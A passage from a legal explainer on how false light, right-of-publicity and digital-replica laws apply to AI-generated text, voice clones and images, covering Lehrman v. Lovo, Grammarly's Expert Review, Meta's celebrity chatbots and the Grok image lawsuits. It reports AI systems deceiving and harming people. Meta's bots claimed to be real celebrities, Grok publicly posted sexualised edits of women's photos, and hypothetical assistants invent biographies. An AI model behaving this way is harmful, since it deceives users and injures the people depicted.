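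*Gertz* later let states require less proof of fault from private people who sue for defamation. The Court has never decided whether states may do the same for false light, and states differ. If Vasskamp were a private person, such as a dentist, she might need to prove only negligence in a defamation suit over an invented theft, but actual malice in a false light suit over an invented act of heroism.

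Several states reject false light claims, including New York, Texas, Florida, Colorado, Minnesota and North Carolina. Their judges mostly reason that false light duplicates defamation without the same safeguards for speech, and that publishers can't predict what a jury will find highly offensive. Even in states that allow the claim, companies generally can't bring it, because it protects personal feelings. A false light claim by Wolf River Electric, which is suing in Minnesota, would fail both because the state rejects such claims and because Wolf River is a company.

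Even in states that accept false light, it adds little to a defamation claim when a statement damages someone's reputation. Plaintiffs often bring both claims over the same words, and California judges usually treat the false light claim as redundant.

### An invented but flattering biography

Suppose an assistant writes that Vasskamp had a violent father, ran away at 14, slept in a bus station and paid for university by cleaning offices. None of this is true, and her father is a gentle retired vet. A news site copies the story into a profile that 50,000 people read.

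The profile clearly meets the requirements of falsity and publicity. A jury could also find it highly offensive, because it attributes invented intimate suffering to a real person. Fault is the hardest element to prove. If the site's editor trusted the assistant and checked nothing, the editor was careless but probably not reckless. Vasskamp would have a much better claim over anything the site published after she had complained and shown that the story was false. Her father might have a simpler case for defamation, since the profile accuses him of violence.

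An invented quotation is usually a weaker basis for a false light claim. If the assistant has Vasskamp say that libraries are the heart of a town, the quotation is false, but no reasonable person would find it highly offensive. A quotation in which she praises the ring road she spent years opposing is harder to classify because it might offend her deeply and also damage her reputation by making her look like a hypocrite. If it does damage her reputation, defamation is the more natural claim.

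The closest precedent comes from New York, although the state doesn't recognise false light. The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a children's biography that invented conversations and wartime heroics for him. New York's highest court ruled for him in 1967 under the state's publicity statute, because the author had knowingly made up so much of the book. New York courts have since applied the ruling narrowly. It also fits generated text badly, because the text has no human author who knows which passages are invented.

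### Whether a private chat is publicity

Under the *Restatement*, publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. One answer to one user falls far short. It is less clear whether thousands of private answers could add up to publicity.

Fame greatly affects how many people read a false claim. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains the invented childhood. If 200 people ask about Vasskamp in a year, about two of them will read it. If a million people ask about a film star, about 10,000 will. The star could compare this to posting the same false letter to 10,000 homes. The company that runs the model could reply that it had 10,000 separate conversations, many with different wording. The star's comparison works better for a search summary that is much the same for everyone.

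A few courts accept a smaller audience if its members, such as colleagues or neighbours, matter especially to the plaintiff. Most of those decisions concern the disclosure of true private facts, a claim with the same publicity requirement. In a state whose courts take this approach, Vasskamp might succeed if the whole council had read the story.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on how false light or the right of publicity applies to a chatbot's text. A false light plaintiff could easily prove the publicity element when Grok replies in public on X.

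### How the right of publicity varies

At least 25 states have publicity statutes similar to New York's, according to an article by the journalist Julia Angwin quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. In other states, the right of publicity comes from judges' decisions, and some states have both.

New York recognizes this right only by statute. Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law forbid the use of a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. California has a similar statute, which provides at least $750 in damages, and a broader right created by judges. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler after she turned down a car advertisement. The statute covered only her actual voice, but a federal appeals court let her sue under the judge-made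 right. Protection after death lasts 40 years in New York and 70 in California. In Tennessee it lasts at least ten years and continues for as long as someone keeps using the identity commercially.

The right of publicity suits imitation much better than error. If an assistant tells a user that Vasskamp stole from a charity, it mentions her name to provide information, and the company isn't using her identity to attract customers. Her publicity claim is therefore weak, and it would be equally weak if the accusation were true. But if a company sells a clone of her voice, customers are paying for her identity. Accuracy defeats a defamation claim, but a more accurate clone does more harm because it is a better substitute for the person.

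### The voice actors' case against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Customers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired them to read scripts and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. Lehrman's customer promised to use the recordings only for research. Sage's customer said her recordings were of test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. According to the actors, both customers worked for Lovo, which sells software that turns text into speech. The actors later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and discovered that Lovo was offering clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

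In July 2025, a federal judge ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. The results in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) were mixed:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York publicity statute | Survived | The word "voice" covers digital copies, just as "picture" and "portrait" do |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it could not give |
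| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could form a binding agreement |
| Copyright in the original recordings | Survived for Sage | Lovo allegedly used her recording itself |
| Copyright in the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright protects a particular recording, not a voice |
| Copyright over training the AI | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint gave too little detail |
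| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices did not identify the source of a product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Other common-law claims | Dismissed | The publicity statute replaces them, or they failed like the trademark claim |

Lovo's main argument against the publicity claim was that New York's 2021 law on digital replicas of dead people implied that replicas of living people were allowed. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a video game character could count as a person's "portrait", so lawmakers had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to treat a cloned voice differently. He also held that Lovo could not escape liability by giving the voices invented names, since the actors' colleagues recognised them.

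The filing deadline was another obstacle, because New York allows one year to sue from first publication and Lovo had been advertising the voices for longer than that. But the software keeps producing new speech, which may restart the one-year period. If other judges agree, companies that sell voice clones could face claims long after launch.

The ruling also means that a customer who buys a cloned voice and uses it in an advertisement could be liable, whatever the seller promises in its terms.

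Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion a useful map, though she may not agree with every detail. The opinion leaves written imitation largely uncovered. New York's list doesn't include literary style, and Oetken distinguished the case from earlier ones in which a fictional character shared some traits with the plaintiff. A chatbot that wrote like Vasskamp under another name would probably not infringe her rights in New York. Lovo raised no free-speech defence, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat a satirist who used a clone.

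### Chatbots that speak as real people

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. In Reuters' tests, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities, and some produced intimate pictures of them. Meta said its rules banned such pictures and direct impersonation, and it removed about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared.

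A defamation claim over an ordinary conversation with one of these bots would be weak, because being portrayed as flirting rarely harms a person's reputation. A publicity claim looks much stronger. People open the chat because of the famous name, and Meta earns money from the time they spend on its platforms. Meta had also paid actors such as Judi Dench and John Cena to use their voices in its assistant, which shows that this kind of permission has monetary value.

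Meta had labelled some of the bots as parodies. A label helps only if the bot comments on the celebrity or turns her into something new, and a bot that only impersonates her does neither. Meta could also invoke Section 230 for the bots that users made, though appeals courts disagree about whether it covers publicity claims.

The writing assistant Grammarly had a feature called "Expert Review" that gave paying users feedback it presented as "inspired" by particular real people. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, they ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, and none of them appear to have given permission. Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that the feature used her name. On 11 March 2026, she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in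 her position. Grammarly has withdrawn the feature.

Angwin is suing under the publicity laws of New York and California and also claims unjust enrichment, according to Top Class Actions (2026). She objects that Superhuman used the experts' published work to create advice they never gave. FindLaw reports that she fears users will blame her if they follow advice attributed to her and get a bad grade.

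Superhuman said in its defence that it named the experts "because their published works are publicly available" and only for educational purposes, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). This would be a good defence for a tool that quoted Pinker's book on style and cited the page, but it is much weaker for one that makes up a comment on a student's essay and puts his name on it. Both states protect names, so the publicity claim doesn't depend on the quality of the advice or require a cloned voice.

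Angwin's claim for unjust enrichment may fail, at least under New York law. Oetken, a judge on the same court, dismissed the voice actors' similar claim because the publicity statute replaces it. No ruling on Angwin's claims was known as of early December 2026.

### The lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images

On 2 January 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued xAI on 23 January on behalf of other people in the same position. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (Rios, 2026), states that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

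The complaint combines many claims, including product defects, negligence, defamation and both of California's publicity rights. The publicity claims allege that xAI used the women's likenesses to sell Grok. On 8 January, xAI restricted the image feature on X to paying subscribers, and Grok began answering requests with a link to a subscription page. The complaint describes the earlier free period as a trial that led users to pay.

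xAI can answer that it never put the woman's picture in an advertisement, and that a user chose her photograph. California's statute also covers the use of a likeness "on or in" a product, however, and the altered image is arguably the product itself. That would be a fairly new use of a law that mostly concerns endorsements and merchandise.

The complaint's defamation claim is that the pictures falsely implied the women had posed for them. Quinn Emanuel sees this as a sign that claims over false implications may extend from text to generated images. But Grok posted its replies beneath users' requests, which weakens the argument. Anyone who saw "put her in a bikini" above the picture would know it was fake, though someone who later received only the picture might not.

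False light could cover images that defamation handles badly. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X on 18 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok removed her hijab in some of the pictures, and that when she reported images, X at first hid them only from her. A picture that falsely shows her without a hijab might not damage her reputation, since many people would think no less of her, but it could still be highly offensive, and Grok posted it publicly. But she would struggle to show a false impression if viewers could see the user's request to Grok.

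The January case now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that nobody shared the images on X, so claims that depend on publicity would be much weaker for her.

The reported rulings are procedural. In July 2026, the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. In late September, he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, where X's terms direct users to sue, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not approved the case as a class action, and as of early December he appears not to have ruled on whether the publicity or defamation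 claims are valid.

Newer laws address such images more directly. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Minnesota banned apps that create such images, effective 1 August 2026, and xAI failed to block the ban, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Neither law requires proof that viewers were deceived or that the company used the picture to sell anything.

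### Laws on digital replicas

A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's publicity statute to cover a person's voice, whether recorded or simulated. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. A general chatbot would probably fall outside that rule because it has many other uses.

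California passed two laws on digital replicas in 2024. AB 2602 makes some contracts unenforceable if they let a company replace a performer's work with a replica without describing how the replica will be used. It doesn't apply if a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 covers replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings.

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a right over replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). According to Piracy Monitor, platforms would be liable if they knew a replica was unauthorised, and the act would override future state laws on replicas.

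The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. The bill had not become law by early December.

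| Law | Who and what it protects | Does it reach text? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people's name, picture, likeness and voice, in advertising or trade | Yes, if the text uses the name commercially |
| New York, section 50-f | Dead people, including replicas of performers | Names in commercial use, but not written imitation |
| California's publicity statute | Living people's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, in products or advertising | Yes, if the text uses the name commercially |
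| California, AB 2602 | Performers who sign contracts about replicas | No |
| California, AB 1836 | Dead celebrities' voice and likeness in films and recordings | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Names in commercial use, but not written imitation |
| NO FAKES Act (a bill) | Everyone's voice and visual likeness | No |

The newer laws therefore do little about text generated by language models. Blackburn's bill would not have covered Gemma's false accusation against her, because the accusation was text, though it would cover a generated video of her confessing to the alleged conduct.

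### News, satire and fiction

All these rights have limits because the First Amendment protects most speech about real people, even when it is sold. A newspaper can print a politician's photograph without asking, and a novelist can write about a president. Oetken notes that New York's statute doesn't cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. California's exempts news, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns.

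The protection for news has limits. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his whole 15-second act. Viewers who had seen it on the news had less reason to pay for it. A voice clone that does an actor's job raises a similar concern.

The main precedent for satire is *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine *Hustler* printed a fake interview, labelled as a parody, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a piece without proving that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Nobody could reasonably have taken the interview as factual, so it didn't meet that standard.

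Fiction gets similar protection. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the network FX over a television drama that showed her giving a made-up interview and calling her sister a "bitch". In 2018, a California appeals court threw out her publicity and false light claims. It held that people don't own their history, and that the portrayal as a whole was not highly offensive.

California courts also ask whether a work is *transformative*, meaning that its creator has added enough to turn the person's likeness into something new. In 2001, the state's supreme court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the comedy act the Three Stooges. A later court ruled against the publisher of a video game that showed the band No Doubt performing songs, because the characters were literal copies of the band doing what it was famous for. A chatbot that simply pretends to be Taylor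 Swift looks more like these cases than like the de Havilland drama.

These precedents apply to the monologue in which Vasskamp boasts of selling the town park. If the user who requested it posts it as an obvious joke about her voting record, it is satire, and her claims against the user and the company would probably fail. Satire is no longer a defence if the user presents it as a leaked recording, because readers could not tell it was a joke. A company that charged for an app called "Talk to Councillor Vasskamp" would be selling her identity, which is a separate problem.

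Some cases between these are harder. If a realistic clone of Vasskamp's voice read the monologue, the first people to hear it could recognize it as satire, but those who received it without the caption could believe Vasskamp had really said it. A judge would then have to decide which audience matters.

### The dispute over broad replica rights

Critics of the NO FAKES Act worry most that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid liability. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice, warned of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a post can get it removed by complaining. A platform loses almost nothing by removing a lawful joke, but could face a penalty of up to $750,000 for keeping an unlawful replica. Even a platform that thought a post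 was 99% likely to be lawful might remove it, since a 1% chance of the maximum penalty is an expected loss of $7,500.

On the Senate floor, Cruz asked whether the bill could apply to satire from sites such as *The Onion*, or to the generated videos that President Trump shares. Senators Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt had also raised free-speech concerns in committee, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

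The bill's supporters answer that it excludes replicas protected by the First Amendment. Blackburn told the Senate that it would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Its co-sponsor Chris Coons added that it had already been through hearings and committee debate. Supporters also argue that doing nothing would be harmful. Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America, a music trade group, said that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), though that doesn't show that this bill is the right response.

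An exclusion for satire would help someone who goes to court, but a platform that has just received a complaint must decide quickly, often without knowing who made the video or why. The critics' concern about this seems well founded. A law can also restrict satirists even when it makes some allowance for satire. A California law on deceptive election content, for example, allowed parody only with a label. The label would have filled the screen in a parody campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls made in 2024 with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down the following year.

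Congress could reduce the risk by making platforms liable only for replicas that a reasonable viewer would take as real. That would protect obvious satire, but it would also let a company sell a cloned voice if it labelled the voice as artificial, which is what voice actors most want to prevent. A separate rule for commercial substitutes, like the one in New York's statute, could protect voice actors without restricting political jokes. An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, would have penalised people who knowingly sent false complaints. This would deter a politician from lying about a video, but it would not deter complaints from one who sincerely believes that nobody may imitate her without permission.
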